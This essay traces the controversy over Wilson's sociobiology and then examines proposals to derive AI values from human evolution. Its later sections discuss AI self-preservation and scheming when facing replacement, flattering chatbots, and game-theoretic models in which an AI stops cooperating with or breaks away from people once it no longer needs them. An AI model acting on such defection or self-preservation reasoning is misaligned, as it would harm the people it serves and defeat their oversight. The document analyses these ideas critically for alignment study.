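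Bernhardi's conclusion follows from his principle. If victory determines what is just, then every successful conquest is just, including one that ends in the massacre of a peaceful people. Correcting his biology would not help, because the conclusion follows from the principle even when all the facts are right. Most people are far more certain that such a conquest is wrong than that victory makes anything just, so they should give up the principle. This argument does not depend on Bernhardi's book, but the book shows that educated people have reasoned this way.

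The sterilisation laws are a harder case for someone who judges policies by the survival of the group. He can say that the biology was wrong, since Carrie Buck's daughter was a capable child and the officials' idea of feeble-mindedness had little to do with heredity. But if the child had inherited a serious disability, he could object to sterilising her mother only if it did not make the group stronger. Someone who believes that Carrie Buck had a right to decide whether to have children could object whether or not it did.

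## Was sociobiology a return of social Darwinism?

Soon after Edward O. Wilson published *Sociobiology* in June 1975, critics placed him in a line of thinkers that ran from Herbert Spencer through the eugenicists. They charged that his theory defended the existing social order, that nobody could test his evolutionary explanations of human behaviour, and that he inferred values from facts. People on both sides often treated these charges as one, but any of them could be true without the others.

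### The letter "Against 'Sociobiology'"

Wilson first offered the book to Harvard University Press as a college textbook on animal societies. *Beyond Controversy* (Stuhrmann, 2026) describes how Wilson and the publisher then decided to sell it to general readers too. The book was mostly about animals, but Wilson kept directing journalists to the chapter on altruism, and they presented sociobiology as a new science with lessons for human society. The *New York Times* put the book on its front page a month before publication. The publicity drew attention to the claims about human beings, which specialist reviewers thought were the weakest part of the book.

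C. H. Waddington praised the book in *The New York Review of Books* that August. On 13 November the magazine printed *Against "Sociobiology"* (1975), in which Allen, Beckwith and colleagues replied to his review. The sixteen signatories included professors, doctors, a schoolteacher and students. The best known were Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, evolutionary biologists who worked with Wilson at Harvard.

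The signatories objected to what they called biological determinism, theories that trace social arrangements to inherited biology. They argued that such theories keep returning, however often scientists refute them, because they give powerful groups a genetic justification for their privileges. Earlier versions, they wrote, had provided "an important basis" for American sterilisation and immigration laws, and for the eugenic policies that led to the gas chambers in Nazi Germany. They called Wilson's book the latest attempt to revive these theories.

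The letter did not say that Wilson supported eugenics, but its comparison was unfair because it quoted no proposal from his book about who should have children. Genetic explanations of behaviour can also help people. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, can cause severe brain damage in children, but doctors who know the cause can prevent the damage with a special diet.

### Wilson's reply and the protest of 1978

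In *For Sociobiology*, which The New York Review of Books printed on 11 December, Wilson (1975) called the letter's accusation about Nazi policy "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false". He complained that he had learned of the letter only three days before it appeared, although two of the signatories worked in his building. He spent much of his reply accusing the signatories of misquoting him.

Wilson was right about slavery. The signatories claimed that he made human slavery seem natural by describing slavery as universal among living things. He answered that his book mentions slavery only in ants and human beings and explains how the two differ. In an article that June, he had also written that ant slavery was too remote from the human kind to offer "any moral or political lesson".

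He was also right about a second passage. The letter quoted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's view that culture has largely replaced genes in human evolution, and then reported Wilson as saying that "the very opposite could be true". Wilson had written those words fourteen lines later to make a different point, that a trait might have a genetic basis even if a few societies lacked it.

The critics did better on a third passage. In *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism* (1976), the Sociobiology Study Group of Science for the People said that Wilson had treated as fact the idea that genetic differences underlie differences between cultures. Wilson (1976) replied in the same issue of *BioScience*, in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, that he had said only that such differences "might predispose" societies towards different cultures. But the group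 had quoted another sentence from the same page, in which he wrote, without a "might", that genes "maintain a certain amount of influence" in the behaviour underlying cultural variation. He admitted in his reply that there was no firm evidence of genetic differences in behaviour between human populations.

In February 1978, members of the International Committee Against Racism poured water over Wilson's head as he was about to speak at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee was separate from Science for the People, and Gould, who was on the same platform, condemned the attack. Lewontin had told the *Harvard Crimson* in 1975 that sociobiology was "not a racist doctrine", because Wilson's main point was that human beings are all alike, but added that any kind of genetic determinism could encourage others, including racism.

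The French journalist Peggy Sastre still describes the campaign against Wilson as one of the most dishonest in recent academic history (Sastre 2025). That description fits the critics' treatment of the Dobzhansky passage, unless they were merely careless, but not their demand for better evidence. The sociologist Ullica Segerstråle, in her history *Defenders of the Truth* (2000), also concluded that the critics often failed to engage with what Wilson had written. But she thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as good science as well as about politics. Wilson was willing to publish a plausible hypothesis and let others test it, while Lewontin thought it irresponsible to speculate about human genes without evidence.

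### Did the theory defend the existing order?

Wilson answered the political charge by pointing out that he had argued that people should accept homosexuality, have fewer children and restrain their inherited tendency to make war. He also accused the study group of the "Fallacy of the Political Consequent", the assumption that each biological or psychological theory leads to one political position. His example was the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who shared the group's belief that the environment shapes behaviour but drew political conclusions that the radical left hated. Wilson also quoted Noam Chomsky's warning that if people had no inherited nature, rulers could claim the right to mould them.

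This is a good answer to anyone who thinks genetic influence on behaviour implies conservative politics. But the study group had said its subject was how such theories work in society, whatever their authors intend, so Wilson's good intentions do not settle that question.

The 1975 letter quoted Wilson's claim that much of human sexual behaviour and domestic life follows from an ancient division of labour, in which men hunted and women gathered plants. The signatories thought his theory had produced a world very like the one he lived in. A month earlier, in the *New York Times Magazine*, Wilson had guessed that men would continue to hold more than their share of positions in politics, business and science even if women had the same education and equal access to every profession. He added that this guess, even if correct, could not justify anything less than sex-blind admission and free personal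 choice.

Wilson did not recommend keeping women out of any profession. According to *David Sepkoski examines whether racism influenced the ideas of a renowned scientist* (University of Illinois, 2022), many readers nevertheless thought Wilson's speculations about sex differences justified imbalances at work. Suppose a company has fifty managers and only three are women. A director who has read Wilson may conclude that few women want the job, and never check whether the company has been turning good candidates away. He may have accepted a false explanation because it is convenient, though he has not inferred a value from a fact.

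Wilson's evidence was poor. He inferred that the division of labour between the sexes had a genetic origin because it persisted in most agricultural and industrial societies. But those societies also barred women from many occupations, which would produce the same pattern without any genetic difference. Women were a small minority of American medical students in 1970 and a majority by 2019. This does not refute his guess about politics, business and science, but it shows that past proportions are weak evidence of what people will do when the rules change.

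Wilson came closest to the older social Darwinists when he discussed social class. Sumner had called millionaires products of natural selection, and Wilson considered a similar idea, that hypothetical genes for worldly success might collect in the upper classes as their owners rose. The study group quoted this as an example of inventing genes and then treating them as real. Undark's *New Evidence Revives Old Questions About E.O. Wilson and Race* (2022) reports that Wilson concluded there was little evidence of marked genetic differences between classes. The study group did not mention this conclusion.

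Most of what Wilson wrote in 1975 was not social Darwinism. He did not want to leave the poor to starve or let strong nations conquer weak ones. But the critics were right that a biological explanation can make an inequality seem unavoidable. Wilson encouraged that impression when he wrote in 1976 that his findings should make people wary of "radical social change based on utopian intuition". Such caution is reasonable only if the findings are reliable.

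### Could anyone test the explanations?

The study group complained that sociobiologists could explain any behaviour, attributing selfishness to individual selection, help for relatives to kin selection, and help for anyone else to reciprocity. It said these explanations could not be tested and called them "just-so" stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features.

Wilson replied that his book compared competing hypotheses, including that a behaviour is not adaptive. He said biologists had already tested many of these hypotheses on animals. He offered his account of early human warfare only as a working hypothesis.

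Researchers can test such stories, and one of the group's own examples, Wilson's explanation of homosexuality by kin selection, has so far done badly. By Hamilton's rule, if homosexuality led a man to have two fewer children, his help would have to enable his brothers and sisters to raise more than four extra children. Surveys in the United States and England later found that gay men were no more generous to their relatives than heterosexual men. In Samoa, researchers found that the *fa'afafine*, feminine males who are attracted to men, were more willing to help nieces and nephews, but not that this help led to enough extra children.

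The critics also overstated their case about genes. Bert Hölldobler, who studied ants with Wilson, recalls in Skeptic that at a debate in 1976 Lewontin denied there was any evidence that infants' basic facial expressions are innate. When Hölldobler, who was in the audience, began to list the evidence, Lewontin conceded that Hölldobler knew more about it. Later studies of twins and genomes found that genetic differences contribute to many differences in behaviour between individuals, but they did not show that natural selection had produced the particular social arrangements Wilson discussed.

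Gould and Lewontin made a better argument in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. A builder who sets a dome on round arches gets these spaces whether or not he wants them, but the mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same kind of mistake. In their view, biologists divided an animal into traits, invented a use for each, and replaced any explanation that failed with another of the same kind, without considering that a trait might be a by-product or the result of chance.

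One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a theory, which Wilson had used in *On Human Nature*, that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. Gould and Lewontin cited evidence that the Aztecs had plenty of other protein, and thought the theory explained an elaborate religious and political system by one of its minor effects.

Defenders of adaptive explanations replied that looking for a trait's use is a good way to begin, as long as one then checks the answer. Someone who asks what a heart is for will learn more than someone who assumes it is a by-product. The defenders are right, and their point is compatible with Gould and Lewontin's warning. A biologist who suspects that a behaviour is an adaptation should say what she would expect to find if it were a by-product.

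Philip Kitcher, who later distinguished four ways of connecting biology with ethics, examined Wilson's reasoning in *Vaulting Ambition* (1985). He thought that much research on animals was careful and that the trouble began with ambitious claims about human nature. He reconstructed the usual argument in four steps, which the example of sex roles illustrates:

1. Dividing the work between male hunters and female gatherers would have given people the most surviving children in their usual environment.
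2. Nearly all hunter-gatherers divided the work this way, so natural selection must have produced the behaviour.
3. Selection requires genetic differences, so these people must have differed genetically from ancestors who lived otherwise.
4. The behaviour is genetic and adaptive, so changing the social environment will hardly alter it.

Each step can fail even if the one before it is true. Women with infants to nurse might have worked out for themselves that gathering near the camp was easier than chasing antelope, and taught their daughters the same. Even if genes did influence the choice, they might have little effect in an environment as different as a city with nurseries and bottled milk.

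Kitcher also argued that claims about human beings need more evidence than claims about beetles, because mistakes do more harm. This is the best reason for connecting the political charge with the scientific one. By this standard, Wilson should not have published his guess about women's ambitions in a national magazine without better support. The standard does not justify rejecting a well-supported theory because of its politics.

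The charge therefore holds for much of what Wilson wrote about humans, but not for sociobiology as a whole. Research on animal behaviour flourished, and Times Higher Education reported at the book's twenty-fifth anniversary that universities around the world used it as a standard textbook. People who study human behaviour in evolutionary terms now seldom call themselves sociobiologists. In another anniversary essay, *The Legacy of Wilson's Sociobiology for the Human Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences*, Sear (2025) attributes much of the original criticism to Wilson's "bombastic style" and speculations.

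### Did Wilson infer values from facts?

The 1975 letter summarised Wilson's reasoning as "what exists is adaptive, what is adaptive is good, therefore what exists is good", but he had not argued this. In his magazine article he had called the step from what is to what should be a "dangerous trap", and warned that a tendency to war that once helped our ancestors could now lead to global suicide. The signatories noted that he called some behaviour maladaptive, such as hostility to strangers, but said he used his own preferences to decide what counted as maladaptive.

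Five months after warning against the fallacy, Wilson came close to committing it himself. He wrote in *BioScience* that, if his biological interpretation was correct, people have innate rights "rooted in the ineradicable drives for survival and self-esteem". But people also have drives to dominate others, and nobody thinks these give them a right to do so. Wilson argued that if culture alone had created human rights, culture could equally well abolish them. That would be alarming, but it does not show that rights come from our drives. By the end of the decade he was recommending values on the basis of human evolution and playing down the fallacy.

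So the signatories misdescribed Wilson's argument in 1975 but were right to suspect a problem. When the philosopher Stuart Hampshire criticised *On Human Nature* in 1978, some of them wrote to The New York Review of Books, welcoming his account of its philosophical flaws but complaining that he had neglected the social and political issues, which they considered central. Yet Hampshire's kind of criticism has lasted better than theirs, because it would apply even if Wilson's biology were correct and nobody ever misused it.

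### Wilson's support for J. Philippe Rushton

Wilson died in December 2021. Two months later, two pairs of researchers revived the question of racism by publishing letters from his papers in the Library of Congress. The letters concern J. Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist who claimed that races differ genetically in intelligence and sexual behaviour.

Farina and Gibbons (2022) report in *The Last Refuge of Scoundrels* that in 1986 Wilson sponsored a paper by Rushton on altruism and mate choice in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One review was very unfavourable, and Wilson asked Rushton whether they could "safely" bypass the criticisms. In 1987 Wilson declined to sponsor a paper on racial differences, saying it would be "counterproductive for both of us", but offered to referee it if Rushton found another sponsor.

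The paper misused a theory that Wilson had helped to develop, which contrasts species that produce many young and care for them little, like Spencer's cod, with species that produce few and care for them a great deal, like his elephants. Rushton applied it to human races, and claimed that black people had evolved to have more children and less intelligence. *Ideology as Biology*, by the historians Mark Borrello and David Sepkoski in The New York Review of Books, quotes the report Wilson wrote when Rushton sent the paper to another journal. Wilson called the paper "brilliant" and recommended publication. A second referee objected that the theory explains differences between species, not between human groups, and the journal rejected the paper.

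In 1990, when Rushton appealed against a poor rating from his university, Wilson wrote to the appeals committee that Rushton's work was sound. Wilson also helped him win support from the National Association of Scholars, a conservative organisation. Rushton won his appeal and kept his post.

The biostatistician Gregory Mayer called the letters "small beer" on the blog Why Evolution Is True, because he thought Wilson was mainly defending academic freedom. But another post there, *More accusations that E. O. Wilson was a racist* (2022), called the relationship "unsavory and unwise". Academic freedom might explain why Wilson opposed punishing Rushton, but it gave him no reason to call the paper brilliant. Hölldobler admits that the recommendation was "a serious misjudgment". He suggests that Wilson had not studied Rushton's work closely, and sympathised with Rushton because he seemed to face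 the kind of attack Wilson had suffered. This may well explain Wilson's motives, though he of all people should have noticed the misuse of his own theory.

Hölldobler also points to Wilson's public statements. In 1981 Wilson wrote that the scientific study of social behaviour gives no justification for racism, and in the 2004 edition of *On Human Nature* he denied that discrete human races exist. Segerstråle said in 2022 that she stood by her analysis. The letters show that Wilson privately encouraged the kind of racial theory his critics had feared sociobiology would support. But they date from more than a decade after *Sociobiology*, so they do not show that the book was racist or that its critics quoted it fairly.

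Wilson told the appeals committee that racism is the use of a scientific description of racial differences to advocate discrimination, not the description itself. This defence relied on the distinction between facts and values, and it would have been fair if Rushton's description had been sound. The second referee could see from the biology alone that it was not.

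## Proposals to take AI values from human evolution

Edward O. Wilson hoped that biology would help people choose a moral code for themselves. Several writers now look to human evolution for the values that AI systems should act on, or for clues about the values such systems will have. A system's value target is the values its developers intend it to act on. If a hospital uses AI to schedule operations, for example, someone has to decide whether the sickest patients or those who have waited longest should come first. A system that pursues the wrong target more effectively may do more harm.

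Goals for an AI are hard to specify because people leave out whatever they take for granted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make people happy, and it measures happiness by counting smiling faces. The easiest way to get a high count is to fill the universe with tiny smileys. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. But nobody has shown that these idealised people would wish for the same things.

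Writers who turn to evolution for a firmer basis for AI values may be explaining why people have certain values, defining "human values", or justifying action on those values. Developers need a justification before they build a system that will affect millions of people, because a definition establishes only what the term refers to.

### Shared evolved preferences

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 December 2025, Roger Dearnaley (2025) imagines AI systems that already want to help people and ask what "human values" means. He would tell them that human values are the preferences about outcomes that people share because they evolved them. Some are about what people want for themselves and their families, which might include all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting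 that most of the money belongs to someone else. He also includes simpler tastes, such as liking flowers and mild weather.

He does not think evolutionary psychology can supply a full list yet, and he admits that much of the field consists of plausible guesses, but he wants the AI systems to use it as a guide to what to look for. He also says he is not deriving an "ought" from evolution. When he writes that people should do something, he usually means that humans tend to judge that they should, or that an engineer would recommend it to satisfy the customers, in this case the whole human race.

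Dearnaley defines human values and uses evolution to explain them, but does not try to justify them. Like Wilson, he proposes looking for values in evolved human nature, but unlike Wilson, he does not claim that the survival of the gene pool is the most important value. He uses this definition because people want AI to serve them. This is practical advice of the kind that follows from "we want to survive", and the is–ought gap is no objection to it. But the advice depends on which people the AI serves and which of their wants it satisfies.

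The definition leaves many choices open. Suppose an AI has to rank a society with great individual freedom, one with greater cohesion, and human extinction. Nearly everyone would put extinction last, but people disagree about the two societies. Dearnaley would let the AI rank the societies in either order, as long as extinction comes last. Mathematicians call an incomplete ranking like this a partial ordering. It rules out the worst mistakes but doesn't settle most of the questions that divide people.

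He suggests that some disagreements may follow an evolved rule. If people who grow up in dangerous times care more about cohesion, and this tendency is an adaptation, he would include it in the definition. A government could then change the AI's target by keeping children frightened. He also says he has not worked out what to do if 96 to 98 per cent of people share a value for genetic reasons and the rest do not. If most people enjoyed company and a few needed solitude, an AI that acted only on the shared preference would make the few miserable.

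### Tribalism and dominance

A reader objected in the comments that taking values from evolutionary psychology is likely to lead to tribalism, because concern for everyone is "a late and strange development". The reader added that human values include ambition and a desire to dominate, so copying them into an AI would not make it safe.

Dearnaley agreed that evolution had made people favour small tribes, but he argued that this tendency is now maladaptive. In a connected world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, he thought intelligent people should treat the whole species as their tribe, since extinction would be permanent. The reader answered that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying one another at that moment.

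That reply shows only that people do not always follow prudent advice, not that the advice is bad. A better objection is that prudence protects only people whose destruction would endanger others. If an island people had no weapons, no allies and nothing to trade, a mining company could take their land without any risk of nuclear war. Dearnaley wants fairness to cover every human because he thinks global trade has made us all one society, but that reason does not apply to the islanders, who take no part in that trade. To protect them, he would have to put concern for every human directly into the target, whether or not that concern helps the rest of humanity survive.

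He has a better answer about dominance, which is that an AI should not have human drives of its own. It should respect every person's right not to be killed without claiming the same right for itself. The reader made a similar point about taste, that an AI can take account of people's love of plants without wanting plants itself. This deals with the AI's own ambition but not with that of the people it serves, since an AI with no wish for power could still help one country to conquer another.

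### The values of a better-adapted human being

Dearnaley expects AI systems to consider how to handle preferences that no longer suit people's environment, such as the taste for sugar and fat, which now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. The systems could satisfy people's actual preferences, or those people would have if they were perfectly evolved for their present environment. He recommends something close to coherent extrapolated volition, based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

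The added condition resembles Spencer's claim that more evolved conduct is better, and it has a similar weakness. Where contraception is easily available, people with a strong inherited desire for many children will probably leave more descendants than others. Humans better adapted to the modern world might therefore want eight or ten children, but few couples with two would conclude from this that their own values were mistaken.

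Sugar seems different because most people who eat too much of it also want to be healthy. That wish gives them a reason to resist the craving, and would do so even if neither desire had evolved. Yudkowsky's original conditions already cover this case, since someone who knew more about diabetes and was more the person they wished to be would probably eat less sugar.

### Does a tool have moral weight?

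Dearnaley also uses evolution to argue that people should treat AI as a tool. The biologist Richard Dawkins calls a beaver's dam part of the beaver's "extended phenotype", meaning the effects of its genes outside its body. A dam has no interests of its own, and evolution shapes it for the beaver's benefit. Dearnaley thinks AI has the same relation to humans. An evolved creature looks after itself, so people can at best make an alliance with it, whereas they may be able to build an AI that cares only about their well-being. He calls it a maladaptive mistake to give such a machine moral weight. He treats a human mind copied into a computer differently, because its motives would have evolved.

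Dearnaley sensibly warns that if people gave legal rights to a powerful system that did not share their aims, they might be unable to revoke them. That warning applies whether or not the system evolved, but his claim about moral weight needs more support. He sets aside whether AI can suffer because evolution favours an alliance only if it is advantageous. But people have reasons to avoid cruelty that have nothing to do with their fitness. If a company built a machine that felt agony and never complained, hurting it would be cruel even if this had no effect on human survival. Dearnaley describes his conclusion as prudent advice rather than a moral rule, so it does not refute this point.

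### Would any intelligent agents reach the same rules?

The software engineer DeLesley Hutchins doubts that people can keep full control of AI and looks for rules that AI systems would have their own reasons to follow. He starts from the theory of morality as cooperation, which Curry and his colleagues tested against anthropologists' reports. In *Morality as Cooperation Part II* (2024), he argues that intelligent agents who can gain from cooperating will have to agree on a moral code, even if their aims differ.

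In Hutchins's account, an agent first judges whether a particular act is good or bad for itself. It then forms a general rule about acts of that kind and asks what would happen if everyone followed the rule, a step that comes from Immanuel Kant. Hutchins imagines one agent that wants to make paperclips and will kill to do so, another that wants profit, and a third that wants to preserve wildlife. If every agent were free to kill the others, none could safely pursue its aims. The group would therefore forbid killing and unite against the paperclip maker unless it accepted the rule. If it did, it could still make paperclips, perhaps from steel bought from the profit-seeking agent.

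Hutchins expects such agents to arrive at many familiar rules, including honesty, respect for property and punishment for those who break the code. He also proposes testing codes in simulations, where agents would learn by trial and error to pursue their own aims within a code. The codes of the most successful groups would survive and change.

Hutchins explains why agents might adopt moral rules, and also tries to justify those rules to each agent by appealing to what it already wants. Darwin had similarly suggested that people might learn to help others from the "low motive" of expecting help in return. The justification fails when an agent can gain by breaking a rule that it wants everyone else to keep. A thief may agree that universal theft would ruin him and still steal when nobody is looking. Hutchins relies on detection and punishment to prevent this, so his argument is weakest where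 others cannot detect or punish the offender.

The simulations could also favour codes that most people would reject. In Choi and Bowles's program, groups with many members who were both generous to one another and hostile to outsiders often destroyed their rivals. If Hutchins let groups fight and chose codes by group success, he might select a code suited to conquest.

### When one side stops needing the other

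A moral code based on mutual benefit has to deal with people who would do better without it. Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) gives the example of a king who is asked to sign an agreement against oppression. He can oppress many people and almost nobody can oppress him, so he has little to gain by signing.

Hutchins's *Morality as Cooperation Part III* accepts that AI could be in the king's position. People are similar enough in physical strength that a few weaker ones together can overcome the strongest, so nobody can control a large group without help. An AI system with enough machines might not need help. Hutchins expects AI to keep cooperating while people provide something valuable, such as maintenance for data centres. He thinks the danger would increase greatly if the human share of the economy fell too low, and compares this with the arrival of European settlers in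 America, who had much more power than the native peoples and little interest in trading with them.

A small repeated game illustrates the problem. Suppose an AI and a group of people interact in rounds, with a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. The AI gains 3 units in every round of cooperation. It can cheat the people once and gain 5, but they will never cooperate with it again, and it will then gain only what it can produce alone. The expected number of rounds is ten, so cooperation is worth 30 units to the AI. Cheating is worth 5 units plus whatever the AI can produce alone over the nine expected rounds that remain. The last column of the table shows how large a one-time penalty for ending cooperation would have to be to make continuing worthwhile for the AI.

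| AI's output alone per round | Total if it cooperates | Total if it cheats at once | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 23 | None |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | More than 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 41 | More than 11 |

Cheating becomes the better choice once the AI can produce about 2.8 units alone, although cooperation still brings it 3, so the danger begins before the AI is fully independent. If both sides knew exactly when cheating would become the better choice, cooperation could end much sooner, because the people would refuse to cooperate in the round when they expected the AI to cheat. The AI would then lose nothing by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

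The result changes if the AI cares about the people. Suppose they gain 3 units in each round of cooperation, nothing in the round when the AI cheats them and 1 in each round afterwards. Cooperation is then worth 30 units to them and being cheated 9. If the AI could produce 4 units alone but gave their gains the same weight as its own, it would count 60 units for cooperating and 50 for cheating, so it would keep cooperating. If it could produce more than about 5.1 units alone, its own gains would outweigh their losses and it would cheat them. Dearnaley wants an AI that counts only human well-being, and such an AI would always cooperate in this game, however productive it became.

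Mutual benefit can explain why an AI that needs people treats them well. Once the AI no longer needs them, mutual benefit gives it no reason to continue, just as it gave the debtor no reason to repay a neighbour who was emigrating. Hutchins wants moral concern to extend as widely as is practical, but admits that he cannot give a clear reason for this from first principles.

### Keeping cooperation stable

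Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, asks how long cooperation between people and AI could remain stable under competition. He assumes that AI systems will at first need people to act in the physical world, because using existing human institutions takes fewer resources than replacing them. His "dependence ratio" is the share of essential resources, such as energy, computing power and transport, that must still go through people. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as machines take over the work.

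In his model, AI systems can break away once this ratio is low enough and independence benefits them sufficiently more than cooperation. The process can also speed itself up. If AI systems become more capable, building machines that work without people becomes worthwhile. These machines free more resources for AI, making it more capable still.

Laws and other institutions can slow this down by rewarding cooperation or penalising independence. If independence yields 12 units and cooperation 9, the rewards and penalties must together be worth more than 3 units. If the yield from independence rises to 20, they must be worth more than 11. Waldner adds that people could use AI to increase their own abilities, which would make them more valuable partners. In the repeated game, if this raised the AI's gain from cooperation from 3 units a round to 4, the AI would keep cooperating until it could produce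 about 3.9 alone. That would delay the end of cooperation, but would prevent it only if people kept improving as fast as the machines.

In Waldner's model, institutions play the role of Thomas Huxley's gardener. But the gardener was much more powerful than his plants, whereas a government that tries to penalise AI systems may depend on them for its electricity and its army. Waldner acknowledges that enforcement is fragile and usually requires a crisis, a coalition or mutual vulnerability. He presents his measures as tools to prepare now and use when conditions allow.

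The model explains when cooperative behaviour would survive. It does not show which behaviour is good, and Waldner considers several theories of what moral values are without choosing one. In one of them, human moral judgement is an incomplete and distorted picture of a deeper moral structure. He writes this as

*human judgement* = *W* × *moral structure* + *B*

where *W* stands for the detail that people lose because their minds are limited, and *B* for distortions that helped their groups survive. He hopes that researchers can separate the two by looking inside language models for moral distinctions that remain the same across cultures and models.

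This repeats Street's worry about distorted judgements, and her question of how anyone could correct them applies here too. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 7 cannot tell whether they are 5 and 2 or 4 and 3. Similarly, researchers can observe human judgements but not the moral structure behind them. A distinction found in every culture might be a moral truth, or a bias that helped people survive everywhere. Loyalty to one's own group is widespread enough to pass Waldner's test, yet it is one of the values he suspects are distorted. Comparing language models does not remove the problem, because they learned from texts by people with the same biases.

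### Values without drives

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, uses evolution to explain why AI differs from living things. A living organism constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops. Heylighen argues that the distinction between good and bad comes from this, since some conditions help an organism to keep going and others threaten it. Natural selection gave organisms ways to tell these conditions apart in time to respond. An animal that dislikes bitter berries, for example, can spit out a poisonous one instead of dying from it. More complex animals have many such mechanisms, which sometimes conflict, and humans can also imagine future outcomes and choose between them.

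Language models do not maintain themselves in this way. Engineers keep the electricity on, and if it fails, a model does nothing to restore it. According to Heylighen, models have "acquired preferences" instead of drives. They absorb human values from the enormous amount of text they learn to predict, then adjust their answers to what people approve of. He thinks developers and users select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive rather than domineering. In his view, the real danger is that it flatters people, and he cites reports of chatbots that encouraged users in delusions or suicide.

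Heylighen explains values without defining or justifying a target. Like Spencer, he connects good and bad with what sustains life, but he does not claim that what sustains life is morally right. He thinks developers should make sure language models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned.

His account of where human preferences came from does not settle whether AI is safe. Dearnaley agrees that a language model is not alive but concludes, more worryingly, that a model trained to imitate people can imitate their desire to survive. He mentions models that start scheming when someone talks of replacing them. This behaviour could be dangerous even if the model felt nothing and had no need to maintain itself.

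An AI may also protect itself because of its task. If someone tells it to keep a website running for a year, it may work out that it cannot do so after being switched off. Heylighen denies that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and survival. He argues that no physical computer could calculate the value of every possible outcome, and that intelligence needs learned values to pick out what is relevant. But a system can identify things that are nearly always useful without calculating everything, just as a chess program avoids giving away its queen without examining every possible game.

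Selection for usefulness also does not guarantee harmless behaviour. Breeders made some guard dogs aggressive by selecting them for usefulness. An army might find a domineering AI very useful, and a company might prefer one that ruined its competitors. Unlike Heylighen, Waldner assumes that competition will favour AI systems that persist and gain influence and resources. Either could be right in a particular market, depending on who chooses the systems and what they want from them.

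### Following the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism is a movement to develop AI and other technologies as fast as possible. Two of its founders, who used the names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out its principles in an online essay in 2022. They wanted to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a physical tendency for matter to organise itself into systems, such as life and civilisation, that are better at capturing and using energy. They felt no special loyalty to biological life, and if machines could continue this process better than humans, they would see that as a reason to favour machines.

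Unlike Dearnaley, the founders treat a natural tendency as a reason for action. They repeat Julian Huxley and Waddington's claim that people should carry the main direction of evolution further, and they extend it from living things to the whole universe. Dobzhansky asked why we should assume that a direction we have not chosen is good, and his question applies to the founders too. The universe has no will in the ordinary sense, and people cannot obey or refuse a tendency in matter as they could a request.

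Energy use is also a poor measure of what is good. A planet covered with automatic factories that nobody needed might use much more energy than one full of happy people. An accelerationist who preferred the happy people would be judging by happiness, and one who preferred the factories would need a reason other than their energy use.

The benefits of past growth give accelerationists a better argument. Technology has helped people live longer, escape hunger and communicate across the world, and delays to new medicines can kill people. This is a serious reason to develop some technologies quickly, but it depends on the value of the lives they improve, so it does not support replacing humans with machines that merely use more energy.

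Dearnaley regards human extinction as almost the worst possible outcome, while accelerationists who follow their founding essay could accept it if intelligent machines took over. Both start from accounts of how nature produced intelligence, but they disagree because Dearnaley wants AI to serve human preferences and the founders of effective accelerationism want to continue a trend. A developer could not decide which of them to follow by gathering more evidence about evolution.

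### If some human values are mistakes

Joyce and Street used evolution to cast doubt on moral beliefs, and Dale and Saad ask what such arguments imply for AI. Suppose developers train a system to reflect people's moral judgements, including the judgement that their compatriots matter more than foreigners. If such an argument discredits that judgement, a system that copied it would be acting on a mistake. The developers could remove it, but they would have to rely on other judgements to decide what to keep, and these may have a similar evolutionary history. If the argument discredited all moral beliefs, as Joyce's is meant to, the developers would have no justified values left to give the system.

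This is a problem for anyone who defines the target by its evolutionary origin. Dearnaley selects values because people share evolved adaptations for them, and a debunker is suspicious of values with that kind of history. He can answer that he never claimed the values were true. But the developers would then need some other reason to act on them, such as respect for what people want, and a debunker could ask where that reason came from too.

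Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had earlier suggested that people who are unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its plausibility, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose that 55 of 100 delegates put compatriots first and 45 count everyone equally. If the larger group cares most about keeping a local hospital open, the smaller group might vote for that in return for votes to send famine relief abroad. A good debunking argument might reduce the larger group from 55 delegates to 40, but not to zero.

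A moral parliament suits debunking arguments because philosophers disagree about how much these arguments prove. It would be reckless to build a powerful AI on the assumption that Joyce's argument is sound, or on the assumption that it is worthless. But someone still has to choose the delegates. A developer who thought the preference for compatriots was a harmless instinct might give it 60 seats, while one who thought it was a bias might give it 10. The parliament also represents only the views that somebody thought to include, so people the developers overlook may have no delegate.

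### What developers can learn from evolution

Evolution is more useful to developers as evidence about people than as a source of moral authority. It can help developers notice when people's choices are a poor guide to what they want. If an AI learns someone's tastes only from what they click on late at night, it may infer that they want sweets and frightening news. A developer who knows why people find these hard to resist has a reason to ask them what they would choose at a calmer moment. The developer should then test the evolutionary explanation, because such explanations are easy to invent.

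Dearnaley can defend his definition by saying that developers have to start somewhere and that philosophers have argued about ethics for thousands of years without agreeing. Almost everyone opposes human extinction, so preventing it is a reasonable first requirement. But the support for this requirement comes from that agreement and the reasons behind it, not from how the opposition evolved. If psychologists discovered that people learn their horror of extinction entirely from parents and books, sensible developers would still keep the requirement.

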